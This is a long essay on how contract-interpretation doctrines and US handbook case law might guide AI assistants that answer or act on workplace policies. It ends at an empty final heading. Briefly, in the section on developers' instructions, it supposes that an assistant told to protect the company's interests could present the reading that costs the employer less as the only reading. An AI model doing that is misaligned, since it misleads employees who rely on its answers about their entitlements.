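# Contract Interpretation Doctrines as Models for How AI Reads Workplace Policies

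## Contract interpretation and the AI systems that now apply workplace rules

Contract interpretation is the part of contract law that deals with what an agreement means. Judges and arbitrators (private decision-makers whom parties appoint to settle a dispute out of court) use it when both sides accept the same words but disagree about what they require. Employers now give some of the same work to AI systems. When an employee asks about leave or expenses, a chat assistant built on a large language model finds the relevant policy, answers from it and, in some companies, carries out the request.

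*Ask Ops Chatbot*, a December 2024 public record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a prototype assistant of this kind for British civil servants. In one sample question, someone who has worked at the Cabinet Office for seven years, with a six-month career break, asks about their leave entitlement. The developers added a calculation tool for such questions because language models were weak at mathematical reasoning.

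Suppose the leave policy grants an extra day "after seven years' service", and an employee's seven years include a six-month career break. If the break counts as service, the extra day is due now. If it does not, the employee has six and a half years and must wait. The word "service" allows either reading, because a person on a career break may still be employed but is doing no work. A good HR officer would look for a definition elsewhere in the policy, then check how payroll treated the last person who came back from a break, then perhaps find the letter that granted this one. The payroll record and the letter are extrinsic evidence, meaning anything outside the document that helps to show what it means.

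### Meaning and legal effect

American courts often take their vocabulary for contract interpretation from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that is not a statute but carries great authority. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints section 200, which defines interpretation as finding the meaning of a promise, an agreement or a term, along with the official comments. The comments add that legal effect is a separate matter. A contract to work for less than the minimum wage may be clear, but the law will still give it a different effect from the one the parties agreed to.

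Klass (2018), in *Interpretation and Construction in Contract Law*, follows lawyers in distinguishing interpretation, which identifies the meaning of words or actions, from construction, which determines their legal effect. Scholars have disagreed about how often construction is needed. Francis Lieber, whose 1839 book is the usual starting point, and later the treatise writer Samuel Williston thought it was needed only when a gap or contradiction in the text leaves interpretation without an answer, or when the text conflicts with a higher rule. Arthur Corbin, who wrote a rival treatise, thought that rules of construction always apply, even to clear words, because some legal rule must turn a meaning into an obligation, and Klass agrees with him.

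On Lieber's view, an HR assistant that has found a clear sentence in a policy usually needs to do nothing more. On Corbin's view, it still needs to know whether the document binds anyone and whether a statute overrides it. For example, an assistant that accurately quotes an unlawful wage clause has interpreted the clause correctly but misled the employee about their pay.

Corbin also observed, in a passage Klass quotes, that a reader who sees what legal result will follow from one meaning "may back hastily away from that interpretation" and find another. Klass treats such outcome-driven reading as outside the law's own logic, but he grants that it happens, and that is one reason to care who employs the reader.

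The author's intended meaning also does not always prevail. Under section 201 of the Restatement, if two parties understood a term differently, the first party's meaning prevails when the second had reason to know of it and the first had no reason to know of the second's. For example, if an employer had every reason to know that its staff counted career breaks as service, and issued a binding leave policy without correcting them, it would have a weak case for insisting later on an undisclosed definition.

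When different kinds of evidence conflict, the Restatement usually ranks them by weight. Express terms, the words of the agreement, come first. Course of performance, which is how the parties have repeatedly acted under the contract in dispute, comes second. Course of dealing, which is how the same parties acted under earlier contracts with each other, comes third. Usage of trade, which is what people in that line of business ordinarily do or mean, comes last. So a definition of "service" in the leave policy would normally outweigh payroll's habit, and payroll's habit would outweigh the custom of other employers. The order only helps to choose among reasonable readings; the comments state that it does not override evidence of what the parties actually meant. Courts differ over whether a judge may look at extrinsic evidence before finding the words unclear.

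### The documents

Workplace assistants read four main kinds of document, which differ in who helped write them. The table gives the usual position, mainly in the United States, but some contracts and local laws differ.

| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee handbook | The employer, often from a template | Employees, as a condition of keeping the job; the employer only in some circumstances | The employer, usually alone |
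| Internal policy (leave, expenses, security) | A department of the employer | The staff and managers who work under it | The department that owns it |
| Collective agreement | The employer and a union, by negotiation | The employer, the union and the employees whom the union represents | Both sides together |
| Vendor terms | Usually the vendor; large customers may negotiate | The vendor and the customer company | The vendor alone if the terms reserve that power, otherwise both |

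Most vendor terms are standard-form contracts, which one side writes and offers without negotiation. Handbooks and internal policies originate the same way, whether or not they count as contracts. The drafter is the party that wrote the document, which is usually the employer for workplace rules.

How a term came to be written affects how much a reader should infer from its exact wording. The Restatement presumes that no term in an agreement is superfluous, and its comments treat that presumption as very strong when the parties negotiated carefully and had an expert draft the agreement. The presumption is weaker for a standard form, because forms include provisions that suit only some of the transactions in which people use them. For the same reason, a separately negotiated term outweighs a standardized one, and a handwritten insertion ordinarily prevails over the printed text around it.

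Handbooks contain a lot of this borrowed text. SHRM, the American professional association for HR managers, offers a template disciplinary notice with a blank for the company's name next to a sentence reserving the right to skip disciplinary steps "at its discretion". A company that adopts the form may have thought hard about that sentence, or nobody there may have read it, and an AI system could not tell which from the wording.

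A collective agreement differs from a handbook because workers' representatives help write it. The *Model Contract Language Proposal* from the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union of federal workers, would bar agencies from using AI in place of the deciding official in disciplinary cases. An agency may refuse this language in bargaining, but employees have no comparable way to put such a sentence into a handbook.

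Samberg's *Contract Interpretation* works through a vendor's licence for electronic library resources. One clause reads, "Computational research is permitted only as authorized." Another preserves fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. The library's users start mining the texts by computer, and the vendor complains that nobody asked for authorization. Each side can make a respectable case. The library answers that the fair-use clause is the authorization, and it might add that the vendor learned of the mining early on and did not object. The vendor's best reply is that a specific clause about computational research normally prevails over a general one about fair use, so the authorization must be something separate.

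### What the systems do in 2026

Answering questions is the most common task, and most publicly documented systems do it in a similar way. Software splits the employer's documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its content. When someone asks a question, the system retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and a language model uses them to write an answer, usually with references. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The US Department of Health and Human Services has run an assistant that uses this method since May 2024, according to the *Ask HR Policy* entry in its AI inventory, which classifies the tool as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting.

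That classification makes sense if the tool only finds text, but finding text involves some interpretation. Under the Restatement, readers should interpret a writing as a whole, but retrieval supplies only passages. If the definition of "service" sits in an appendix that the search does not return, the model will answer without it.

The British prototype shows the same difficulty from the developers' side. DSIT says the tool gives no opinion and only retrieves information from policies. But the same record lists instructions to the model that include developer-written rules of priority for conflicting guidance, documents from different years, and cases where one office's policy supersedes another's. The tool was then at the pre-deployment stage, and Apolitical's *AskOps Chatbot*, a later undated notice, still describes it as in early testing with 265 staff.

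IBM's assistant is much larger. It received more than 16 million messages in 2025, by the company's own account in IBM's *AskHR*. Shortly after launch, IBM told its 21,000 first-line managers that they would lose their dedicated HR partners. It also shut the global HR phone line and email address, so managers could get support only through the assistant. Satisfaction fell to −35 on a scale from −100 to +100. It later rose to +74, which IBM attributes partly to faster access to human experts.

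AskHR also carries out HR tasks. Managers use it to transfer employees, and it updates the underlying records. Staff can book a day off by chat, IBM's head of HR technology, Jon Lester, told the trade publication UNLEASH in *AI agents will change your job* (2026). An assistant that books leave has to apply the leave policy, including any part that two people would read differently.

It is hard to judge from outside how often the tool goes wrong. IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise* reports that 94% of interactions in 2024 stayed within the tool and 6% went to a human specialist. These figures measure where conversations ended, so the 94% would include cases where an employee received a wrong answer and believed it. Fortune (2024) reported that humans still handled the more sensitive matters of low performance and misconduct at the time.

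Lester also said that when IBM first tried to load its 7,000 policies, the system could take in only half of them, and that policy documents must now follow a template designed for machine reading. Rewriting policies to fit the template may well make them clearer, but it also lets the drafter settle old ambiguities, quite possibly without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

CVS Health, the American pharmacy company, has also deployed a single entry point for staff requests, from the software firm ServiceNow. TechTarget's *ServiceNow AI push exposes different priorities in HR and IT* (2026) reports that, according to a CVS executive, the IT department wanted the system to reduce calls while HR wanted accurate answers. Harmony (2026), a smaller vendor, claims that its assistant instantly answers about two-thirds of the roughly 1,200 HR requests a month at the security company Cyera. At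 another customer, Mammoth Brands, the system checks budgets for training reimbursements and people approve them. Harmony adds that its system passes a question to HR when it finds no source for an answer. That safeguard is sensible, but it does not help with the career-break question, where the system finds a source that supports two answers.

There is less evidence of AI systems flagging breaches and checking invoices. The US Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists as deployed a tool that reviews grant documents for anomalies, delays and compliance issues, a task that closely resembles comparing a vendor's invoices with the vendor's terms. An invoice checker would soon encounter unclear rules, such as terms that allow "30 days" for payment without giving a starting date.

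The evidence on managers using AI to draft warnings comes mostly from surveys. ResumeBuilder.com, a careers website, commissioned a poll of 1,342 American managers in 2025. Among those who used AI, 88% said they drafted performance improvement plans with it, according to *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*. A fifth said they often or always let AI decide personnel matters without human input. *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), written by employment lawyers for Law and the Workplace, introduces the figures with "if a recent survey is to be believed", and that caution seems right for a commercial poll. Even so, any manager who drafts a warning with AI is asking it to interpret a policy. The form in SHRM's *Written Warning* has a line for the company policy that the employee violated, and filling it in requires deciding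 what the policy forbids.

Employees have the same AI tools. Gordon (2026), in *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes*, describes grievances and replies to disciplinary allegations that have grown long and legalistic, often with little factual detail.

### Why the choice of reading matters

An organisation can be held liable for what its AI assistant tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot misstated the bereavement policy, even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on the website. The award was $650.88, according to MLT Aikins' *That wasn’t me, that was my chatbot*. The claimant was a customer and the chatbot was plainly wrong, so the case does not show what would happen if an assistant gave an employee one of two defensible readings of a policy.

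*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that law has methods for handling ambiguous rules and that AI systems mostly do not. According to the paper, legal officials confront ambiguity both when they write rules and when they apply them, but current ways of aligning AI models to written rules don't address it at either stage. The paper proposes prompts modelled on the canons that judges use and a procedure that rewrites rules until models apply them more consistently. It claims only "initial promise" for the results.

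When a rule can be read two ways, an AI system that must act on it has to choose a reading, and each method of choosing favours someone. Reading the unclear word "service" against its drafter gives the employee the extra day. Following payroll's past practice favours whichever side that practice has favoured so far. Following an instruction from the organisation that deployed the system favours that organisation. Even referring the question to a human favours the employer in the meantime, because the employee goes without the day until somebody replies.

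An employer is commonly both the drafter of its handbook and the deployer that instructs the AI system reading it. When the system reads a vendor's terms, the vendor is the drafter and the employer is only the deployer. A company that objected to reading leave rules against the drafter may therefore favor the same method in a dispute over a vendor's invoice.

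## Whether a handbook or policy is a contract at all

The argument for guiding a workplace AI system by the doctrines courts use on contracts has two premises: that workplace policies are enough like contracts, and that an AI system applying them is enough like a court. Each premise is true in some workplaces and false in others.

### How handbooks became binding

Most American employees work at will, so either side may end the job at any time without giving a reason. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc.* (1985) traces the rule to the late 1800s, when an employer could fire someone for a good cause, no cause or even a morally wrong one. Legislatures later added exceptions, such as bans on firing someone because of race, sex or age. The rule seems to leave little room for a binding handbook, since an employer that can fire people for no reason would appear free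 to ignore its own disciplinary procedure.

Richard Woolley worked as an engineer at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche without a written contract. He started in 1969 and read the company's personnel manual within weeks. In 1978, after he wrote a report on piping problems in one of the company's buildings, his supervisors told him that a general manager had lost confidence in him, and they asked him to resign. He refused, and the company fired him. Woolley sued, relying on the manual, which listed the types of dismissal and the steps managers should take to help struggling employees before firing them. The company replied that the manual only expressed its "philosophy".

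Both lower courts ruled for the company, relying on an older case in which a company officer had promised an employee a job for life to get him to play on the company baseball team. The judges in that case had wanted very clear proof of the promise, and something from the employee beyond his ordinary work. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected the comparison because the baseball promise concerned one man and the manual covered a whole workforce. The court wrote that "when superiors tell you 'it's company policy,' they mean business," so employees with no individual contract would naturally treat the manual as the terms of their job.

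The court treated the manual as an offer of a unilateral contract, in which one side makes a promise and the other accepts by acting, without making a promise in return. Employees who were free to quit accepted the offer by continuing to work. Their work was also the consideration, something given in exchange for a promise, which courts normally require before they will enforce it. A jury could therefore find the dismissal terms binding, unless the company had clearly and prominently disclaimed them.

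Two years later, in *Duldulao v. Saint Mary of Nazareth Hospital Center* (1987), the Illinois Supreme Court set three conditions for a handbook or other policy statement to create contractual rights:

1. The language contains a promise clear enough that an employee would reasonably believe the employer has made an offer.
2. The employer distributes the statement so that the employee knows what it says and reasonably takes it as an offer.
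3. The employee accepts by starting or continuing work after learning of the statement.

The Illinois Appellate Court later stressed that all three must be present. Nora Duldulao, a nurse whose duties included teaching the handbook to new staff, met them easily. The hospital had written that it would never dismiss permanent employees without written warnings or a documented investigation, and that it would give three warnings first except in grave cases. It dismissed her the same day it gave her a "Final Notice".

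The hospital argued that an internal transfer had put her back on probation, when the warnings did not apply. The court noted that employees lacked the protection only during the "initial" probationary period, which she had finished years before. A different clause gave transferred employees a "designated" period, but the hospital had said nothing in it about losing rights already earned. That clause also seemed to concern transfers employees had requested, and she had not requested hers. The court added that unclear language generally counts against its drafter, a rule discussed below.

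Vague assurances fail the first condition. Lexplug's case summary *Brown v. R.R. Donnelly & Sons Co* describes an Illinois appeal in which an employer had written of a "square deal" and "fair treatment", and the judges found no enforceable promise. One handbook can contain both vague assurances and definite promises. In a Minnesota case that the Illinois judges followed, a bank's "Job Security" section promised nothing definite, but its step-by-step "Disciplinary Policy" was an offer. An AI system should therefore ask whether a particular provision is contractual, because a single label for the whole handbook could mislead it.

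The second condition may become harder to apply as employees stop reading handbooks and ask a chat assistant instead. Someone who has never opened the leave policy could learn of a promise from the assistant and keep working because of it. An Illinois court might well accept that as distribution by the employer, though *Duldulao* concerned a printed booklet. A New Jersey court would probably find the question easier, since the *Woolley* court presumed that employees rely on a widely distributed manual.

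### Disclaimers

The New Jersey Supreme Court also told employers how to avoid being bound. They could state very prominently that the manual contains no promise of any kind, that they remain free to change wages and working conditions without anyone's agreement, and that they may fire anyone with or without good cause. New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction for *Woolley* claims, *Personnel Manual Creating a Contract* (1997), has jurors decide whether the manual created a contract and then whether the employer breached it. A related instruction on unwritten personnel practices requires a disclaimer to convey the employer's power to fire in straightforward terms.

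The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Hall v. City of Plainview* (2021) shows what can happen when an employer disclaims the whole handbook in a single sentence. Donald Hall managed the city's municipal liquor store for nearly 30 years until the city dismissed him in 2017. His payroll records, including his last payslip, showed 1,778.73 hours of unused paid time off. The law firm Taft's *When is Your Employee Handbook a Contract?* puts that at roughly 45 weeks of vacation.

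Under the handbook, an employee who left "for any reason" would receive all accrued time up to 500 hours, unless the employee had not given sufficient notice. Elsewhere the City asked employees who wanted to leave in good standing to resign in writing at least 14 days ahead. Before dismissing Hall, the City's interim administrator offered him up to 500 hours' pay if he resigned with sufficient notice. He declined, and the city council voted to dismiss him. The administrator then wrote that Hall would receive all the compensation owed to him. Hall demanded the full 1,778.73 hours, and the City refused to pay for any because he had not given notice.

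In court the City went further and argued that nothing in the handbook bound it. It pointed to two passages in the introduction. In one, it stated that the policies "should not be construed as contract terms." In the other, it denied any intention to create a contract of employment and added that its grievance, discipline and termination provisions did not alter at-will status.

Justice Thissen, writing for a 5–2 majority, held that the longer passage protected the City's power to fire, which Hall was not contesting. He found the short statement ambiguous. The City claimed it could depart from its policies for any single employee, even though it had called them a "uniform and equitable system". The statement could also reasonably be read to mean that the City could change the policies for the future. Thissen also treated accrued time off as a form of pay, which the employer could not take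 back once the employee had done the work. The City had weakened its position by relying on the handbook's own notice rule when it first refused to pay.

The ruling did not award Hall any money. The court sent the contract claim back for a fact-finder to decide what the disclaimer meant, and left the City free to argue that he had not met the notice condition. It also rejected his argument that a Minnesota wage statute entitled him to the payout without a contract. Even if he succeeded on the handbook, its 500-hour cap would be an obstacle to recovering the full sum. Justia nevertheless summarizes the opinion as holding that the City had a contractual obligation to pay him. An AI system that retrieved the summary without the opinion would probably repeat the mistake.

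Chief Justice Gildea, joined by Justice Anderson, thought the case was simple because the City had written that the policies were not contract terms, and judges should enforce clear words even when the result is harsh. She warned that employers across Minnesota had relied on similar disclaimers. She also pointed out that Hall had other remedies, including promissory estoppel, under which a court may enforce a promise without a contract if someone relied on it to their detriment. Thissen answered that such claims require different proof and often offer a narrower route to recovery. He limited the ruling to promises about compensation.

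Even a much more emphatic disclaimer can leave doubt about whether a handbook is a contract. In the Vermont Supreme Court's *Dillon v. Champion Jogbra, Inc.* (2002), the employer had stated in capitals on the manual's first page that its policies were "guidelines only" and not part of an employment contract, and that it could fire anyone at will. It later added a disciplinary procedure with progressive steps, in which it required managers to use training and counselling and promised to act "in a fair and consistent manner".

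Linda Dillon took a new position at the company in the summer of 1998, and her supervisor told her she would need four to six months to feel comfortable in it. About two months later, he told her it was not working out, which he had decided within ten days. The company moved her to a temporary post, which ended in December, without following the disciplinary procedure. The majority held that the manual sent employees "mixed messages" and that a jury should decide whether the company had given up its power to fire at will. The company's conduct also supported this conclusion. Its human resources manager testified that it had historically used progressive discipline for non-salaried staff, and Dillon recalled her saying that the company could not "just get rid of" people. But the supervisor's estimate of four to six months was too vague to be a promise of employment for that long.

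Two judges dissented. Chief Justice Amestoy noted that the company had told managers not to apply the disciplinary steps automatically, and he found it hard to imagine a clearer disclaimer. He seems right if we consider only the first page. The majority's argument depends on reading the whole manual together with what managers did. That argument is more persuasive when the employer has made a detailed commitment and usually kept it.

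American courts disagree about when a handbook or policy is a contract. The Minnesota Supreme Court found no consensus on disclaimers in other states. Iowa's highest court had accepted that a disclaimer can prevent a contract from forming, while Kansas's highest court had treated it as one factor for the jury. Appellate courts in Ohio and Texas had rejected claims for accrued time off because of a disclaimer, but Alabama's highest court had allowed a vacation-pay claim. A company with staff in several states could therefore owe them different things under the same handbook.

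Disclaimers also cause a practical problem for assistants that answer from retrieved passages. The disclaimer is usually in the introduction and the payout rule in the benefits section, so a search for "unused leave when I go" may return only the payout rule. The employee then sees an entitlement with no sign that the employer disputes it. Attaching the disclaimer to every answer would not solve this, because that would imply that the employer owes nothing, which five judges in Minnesota refused to treat as clear.

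### Changing the terms

Employers usually revise their handbooks on their own. The City of Plainview argued that no contract had formed because it could amend its policies at any time. The Minnesota Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employer may reserve the right to change a policy and still owe what it offered while the old version was in force. The court did not have to decide how far the City could change its terms for future work, because the payout policy had stayed in place until Hall's dismissal.

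The position is less clear when the employer did not reserve the right to change its handbook. The Illinois Supreme Court considered this question in *Doyle v. Holy Cross Hospital* (1999). Mary Doyle had been a nurse at the hospital since 1960. Quimbee's *Doyle v. Holy Cross Hospital*, a case brief for law students, recounts that the hospital issued a handbook in 1971 with criteria for choosing whom to lay off. In 1983 it added that the policies could change and were not a contract, and in 1991 it discharged her and three other nurses. *Here's a Disclaimer about Employee Manuals*, a commentary that discusses the case for school districts, limits the decision to handbooks whose promises were definite enough to form a contract and which the employer had reserved no option to change. In *Woolley*, New Jersey's judges had no doubt that employers could generally revise their manuals, but they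 expressed no view on revisions that weaken a binding promise of job security.

An AI system therefore sometimes needs to apply an older version of a policy. If an employer cut its leave payout in June, an employee who earned leave in March may have a claim under the earlier text. When the New Jersey court sent Woolley's case back, it asked for the entire manual in force on the day of his discharge. An assistant that indexes only current policies could not properly answer a question that depends on an earlier version.

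### Vendor terms and internal instructions

Vendor terms fit the contract analogy best. The customer company agrees to them and pays for software or services, so there is seldom any doubt that a contract exists, even when the customer had no chance to negotiate. The parties may still dispute which version applies or whether a particular term is lawful. But an AI system checking an invoice can usually interpret the terms without first asking whether they are binding.

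Internal instructions, by contrast, are usually not contracts. A finance department that tells its managers to review travel claims within five days is organising its own staff and has not clearly promised anything to the employee waiting for the money. The instruction would probably fail the first condition of the *Duldulao* test, and a manager who took eight days would have broken an internal rule but not a contract.

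Employers cannot always rely on that distinction. Hoffmann-La Roche distributed its manual mainly to supervisors, but the terms covered every employee, and the New Jersey Supreme Court thought the company clearly meant all of them to know about the benefits. A document that HR regards as guidance for managers could be treated the same way if employees learn what it says. An AI assistant that searches managers' guidance and quotes it to anyone who asks would make that more likely.

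A policy that is not legally binding still has a meaning that employees need to know. Even if a leave policy is not a contract, someone must decide whether "service" includes a career break. Doctrines of interpretation, which help to find the meaning, work just as well on a non-binding policy. Examples are reading the whole document and looking at how payroll has applied it. Doctrines of construction that allocate the risk of unclear drafting are harder to apply to such a policy, because part of their justification is that someone will be legally bound by the result.

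### Whether the AI is anything like a court

Few workplace AI systems resemble a judge, who is independent of both sides, hears each of them and gives a decision that they must follow or appeal. A system may act as one side's agent, predict what a tribunal would decide, or decide between two sides, and contract doctrine has a different use in each role.

Most HR assistants are agents of the employer in the everyday sense, whatever their status in the law of agency, because the employer selects the system, writes its instructions and can switch it off. People did the same job before the software existed. In the handbook that Nora Duldulao taught from, the hospital told employees that their supervisor or department head would help them with the "interpretation" of unclear policies. Employees would have expected a department head to give an honest account of the policy, including any doubt about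 it, but not to be as impartial as a judge.

A predictor estimates how a dispute would end. Suppose a lawyer had asked an AI system in 2020 whether Plainview's disclaimer would defeat Hall's contract claim. "Probably" would have been a sensible answer, because the district court and the Court of Appeals had both ruled for the City, and the Court of Appeals had upheld handbook disclaimers for decades. But the Court of Appeals had also decided a vacation-pay case the other way in 1998, and the Minnesota Supreme Court later found that decision more persuasive. A good answer would have mentioned the conflict and given a probability. For this task, the doctrines are evidence of what judges are likely to do, and the system needs to identify which state's judges it is predicting.

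An AI system is most like a court when it makes the decision. If it refuses a leave request and no human reviews the refusal, it has settled the matter for the time being, even if the employer calls it a help desk. But it lacks most of what makes a court's reading acceptable to the losing side. The employer alone chose it, and it may have no information about the employee's case beyond a few lines typed into a chat window. An employer and a union could jointly choose a system and agree on what it may consider, which would make it more like an arbitrator.

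An assistant's task in the career-break question depends on its role. As the employer's agent, it may give HR's reading of "service", as long as it labels that reading as HR's. As a predictor, it would estimate which reading an arbitrator or judge would adopt. As a decider, it needs a reason for its choice that it could defend to both the employee and HR.

### What developers tell their models to do

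OpenAI's published rules put its models closest to the agent's role. The Model Spec is the company's public document on how its models should behave. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, ranks the platform (OpenAI itself) first, then the developer, then the user.

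When an employer deploys an HR assistant, the employer, or a software firm acting for it, normally holds the developer's position, and the employee is the user. If the employer instructs the model not to count career breaks as service and the employee asks it to count them, the model would ordinarily follow the employer. When instructions conflict, OpenAI asks models to follow both the letter and the spirit of the higher-ranking one. This suggests that a model should read an unclear instruction by considering what the employer was trying to achieve, much as a loyal employee reads a manager's memo. Courts are less generous to drafters, because they may give little weight to a purpose that one party kept to itself if the other party reasonably understood the words differently.

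The ranking determines whose instructions the model follows, not what a leave policy means. An employer that instructs its assistant to "answer accurately from the leave policy" has asked for a fair reading, and a loyal agent would give one. A vaguer instruction, such as "protect the company's interests when discussing leave", is harder to follow. The model might present the reading that costs the company less as the only one, or it might reason that the company's interests include not misleading its staff.

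OpenAI last announced changes to the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both changes are relevant to HR questions. An employee who asks "When do I get my extra day?" assumes that the career break counts, and an assistant that simply gives a date accepts one side of the dispute without saying so.

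### Whether the employer owes a neutral reading

An employer could object that it owes its staff no neutral interpretation from a tool it pays for. Its lawyers do not advise employees who are suing it, and employees can consult a union, a lawyer or a chatbot of their own. This objection is fair once a dispute has started, and an AI system that helps the employer prepare its defence may then argue for the employer's reading, as a human advocate would.

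This point is weaker when an employee only wants to know the rule. Employees ask the HR assistant because the employer has told them to, and sometimes because the employer has closed the alternatives, as IBM did for a time with its HR phone line. They then rely on the answer when they book a holiday or resign. Some answers may also bind the employer, as a later section explains, and those that do not can still become evidence. The human resources manager's remarks to Linda Dillon, a friend, helped get Dillon's case to a jury. If an assistant told hundreds of employees that the company always gives three warnings, their lawyers could use the transcripts as evidence.

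The employer can therefore keep its own reading without hiding the other one. If Hall could have asked an assistant in 2017 what he would receive if the City dismissed him, a fair answer would have included the 500-hour cap, the notice condition and the doubt about how that condition applied to an employee the City was firing. It would also have included the disclaimer and the possibility that the City might rely on it to pay nothing. He could then have weighed the administrator's offer knowing the risks.

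## The plain meaning rule

Chief Justice Gildea's dissent in *Hall* rested on the plain meaning rule, an old principle that judges should apply a clear document as written. In the rule's usual American form, the judge first reads the document alone and as a whole, then decides whether the words can reasonably have more than one meaning on the facts in dispute. If they can't, the judge applies the single meaning and refuses to consider extrinsic evidence, such as the parties' negotiations, emails and conduct. The parties may bring in that evidence only if the words are unclear.

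New York's highest court applied the rule in *W.W.W. Associates v. Giancontieri* (1990). A buyer had agreed to purchase land that was the subject of a lawsuit, and the contract let "either party" cancel if the lawsuit had not ended by June 1, 1987. It had not ended by then, so the sellers cancelled. The buyer argued that the sellers had no right to use the clause because it existed only for the buyer's protection, and offered evidence from outside the contract to support this. The court refused to consider that evidence because "either party" plainly included the sellers and the contract stated that it contained the whole agreement. The court held that such evidence could help resolve an ambiguity, but that the buyer could not use it to create one.

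The buyer's account was somewhat plausible, since a buyer usually has more to fear from a lawsuit over land than the seller does, but that made no difference under the plain meaning rule.

The rule would work the same way on a leave policy that granted an extra day after "seven years' service, excluding career breaks". An employee might have an email from her manager saying that her career break would count. A judge applying the rule would not use the email to interpret the policy, although the employee might still argue that it was a separate promise.

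### Dictionary, technical and ordinary meaning

Under the plain meaning rule, a reader decides what a word means in one document and whether there is any real doubt about it. A dictionary lists several senses of "service" but doesn't settle which one the leave policy uses. Dictionaries also don't always match how people speak. In *Generative Gap Filling*, the law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2026) cite experiments by Kevin Tobia in which dictionaries, searches of large text collections and the intuitions of ordinary people gave different answers.

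A word's technical meaning is its meaning to people in a particular field. In an American handbook, "exempt" usually means that an employee falls outside the overtime rules, which someone new to the workforce would not guess. Courts generally give a technical term its technical sense when the parties are dealing within that field, but it can be hard to tell when they are. Arbel and Hoffman mention a well-known dispute between a Swiss buyer and a New York seller over whether "chicken" meant only young broilers or also older stewing birds. A reader of the contract alone could miss that the trade might use the word more narrowly than shoppers do.

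Judges also speak of ordinary meaning, which is what ordinary speakers would understand by the words. A word can have an ordinary meaning and still be unclear in some cases. Most people know roughly what landscaping is, but they may disagree about whether it includes installing a trampoline. So even when an AI model describes a word's ordinary meaning well, it may still be unclear how the word applies to the facts.

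### Arguments for the rule, and their weak points

Supporters say the rule makes results predictable. If the text controls, a company can read its contract before a dispute and know its rights and duties. Some scholars therefore want courts to enforce clear terms literally. Lisa Bernstein, whose work Arbel and Hoffman cite, argued that some merchants want the written contract strictly enforced once a dispute reaches a tribunal, even if they were flexible before then.

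But the result is predictable only if readers agree on which texts are clear, and the judges in *Hall* could not. According to Arbel and Hoffman, Ward Farnsworth and two colleagues asked people whether passages from statutes were ambiguous and found that the policies people favoured strongly biased their answers. A judge who calls a text clear may therefore be reporting a personal impression. The experiment concerned statutes rather than contracts, but an HR department and an employee waiting for a day off seem just as open to this bias.

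The rule also guards against false recollections. Once money is at stake, people tend to remember agreements that suit them, and they may sincerely believe what they remember. By then, a witness may also have left the company or died. But the rule also excludes reliable evidence, such as a dated letter granting a career break "with continuity of service", which doesn't depend on anyone's memory. A narrower rule could exclude later testimony about what people meant and still admit documents written before the dispute.

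The argument from equal treatment seems strongest for handbooks. A company with 5,000 employees has one leave policy, and if its meaning depended on what each manager had said, two people with identical records could receive different leave. However, employees covered by the same text can differ in how well they understand it. The employer chose the words, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and some employees may be reading them in a second language. Arbel and Hoffman give the example of a new carpeting subcontractor in Hawaii who did not know the local trade's usage, and having the same text as everyone else would not have helped that contractor much.

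The rule is cheaper to apply as well, a saving that the next section sets against the cost of mistakes.

### Judge Newsom's questions to the chatbots

If plain meaning is what competent readers of English would understand, a system trained on an enormous amount of English might be able to report it. Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit explored this idea in two concurring opinions in 2024, which give his own views and do not bind later courts. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes and criticises both opinions.

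In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a policy covered liability arising from the insured's landscaping work, and the dispute concerned an in-ground trampoline he had installed. The majority decided the case without ruling on what "landscaping" meant. Judge Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and then whether installing such a trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT answered yes, as did Google's Bard. Newsom thought such answers could be useful because the models were trained on so many people's writing. He added that judges can pick whichever dictionary suits them and rarely explain their choice, whereas a judge who consults a chatbot can publish the whole exchange.

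In *United States v. Deleon*, a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the court had to decide whether the cashier had been "physically restrained", which would increase the sentence. Newsom asked three models what the phrase meant, ten times each. The wording of the answers varied, but they consistently defined it as requiring tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. The court nevertheless held that the increase applied. Newsom treated the models as one aid among several and was reassured that they agreed with his dictionary research.

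In both opinions he cited Arbel and Hoffman's earlier article *Generative Interpretation* (2024), which first proposed that courts use language models to read contracts. Arbel and Hoffman wanted a cheap tool that would give judges some evidence of what words commonly mean, not one that would replace judges. They usually gave the model the contract rather than a single word.

One of Arbel and Hoffman's tests concerned Hurricane Katrina. Homeowners' insurance policies excluded damage from "flood", and the homeowners argued that the word did not cover water released by a man-made failure such as the broken levees. A federal appeals court ruled against them. Arbel and Hoffman used ten models to convert the exclusion clause into a list of numbers, as workplace assistants do with policy passages. They also converted terms for natural and man-made causes of flooding, along with a few unrelated terms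 as a check, and measured how close each term was to the clause. If "flood" meant only natural disasters, the natural causes should have been closer. Instead, the two kinds were mixed together, which the professors took as "objective, cheap support" for the court's reading.

The method's inventors cautioned that the measurement could not show whether the words were close enough to make the meaning of "flood" unambiguous, because that is a value judgment for the judge. By their account, the method supplied evidence about meaning, but a human still had to take the decisive step in the plain meaning rule, which is deciding whether the term is ambiguous.

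### Rerunning the tests

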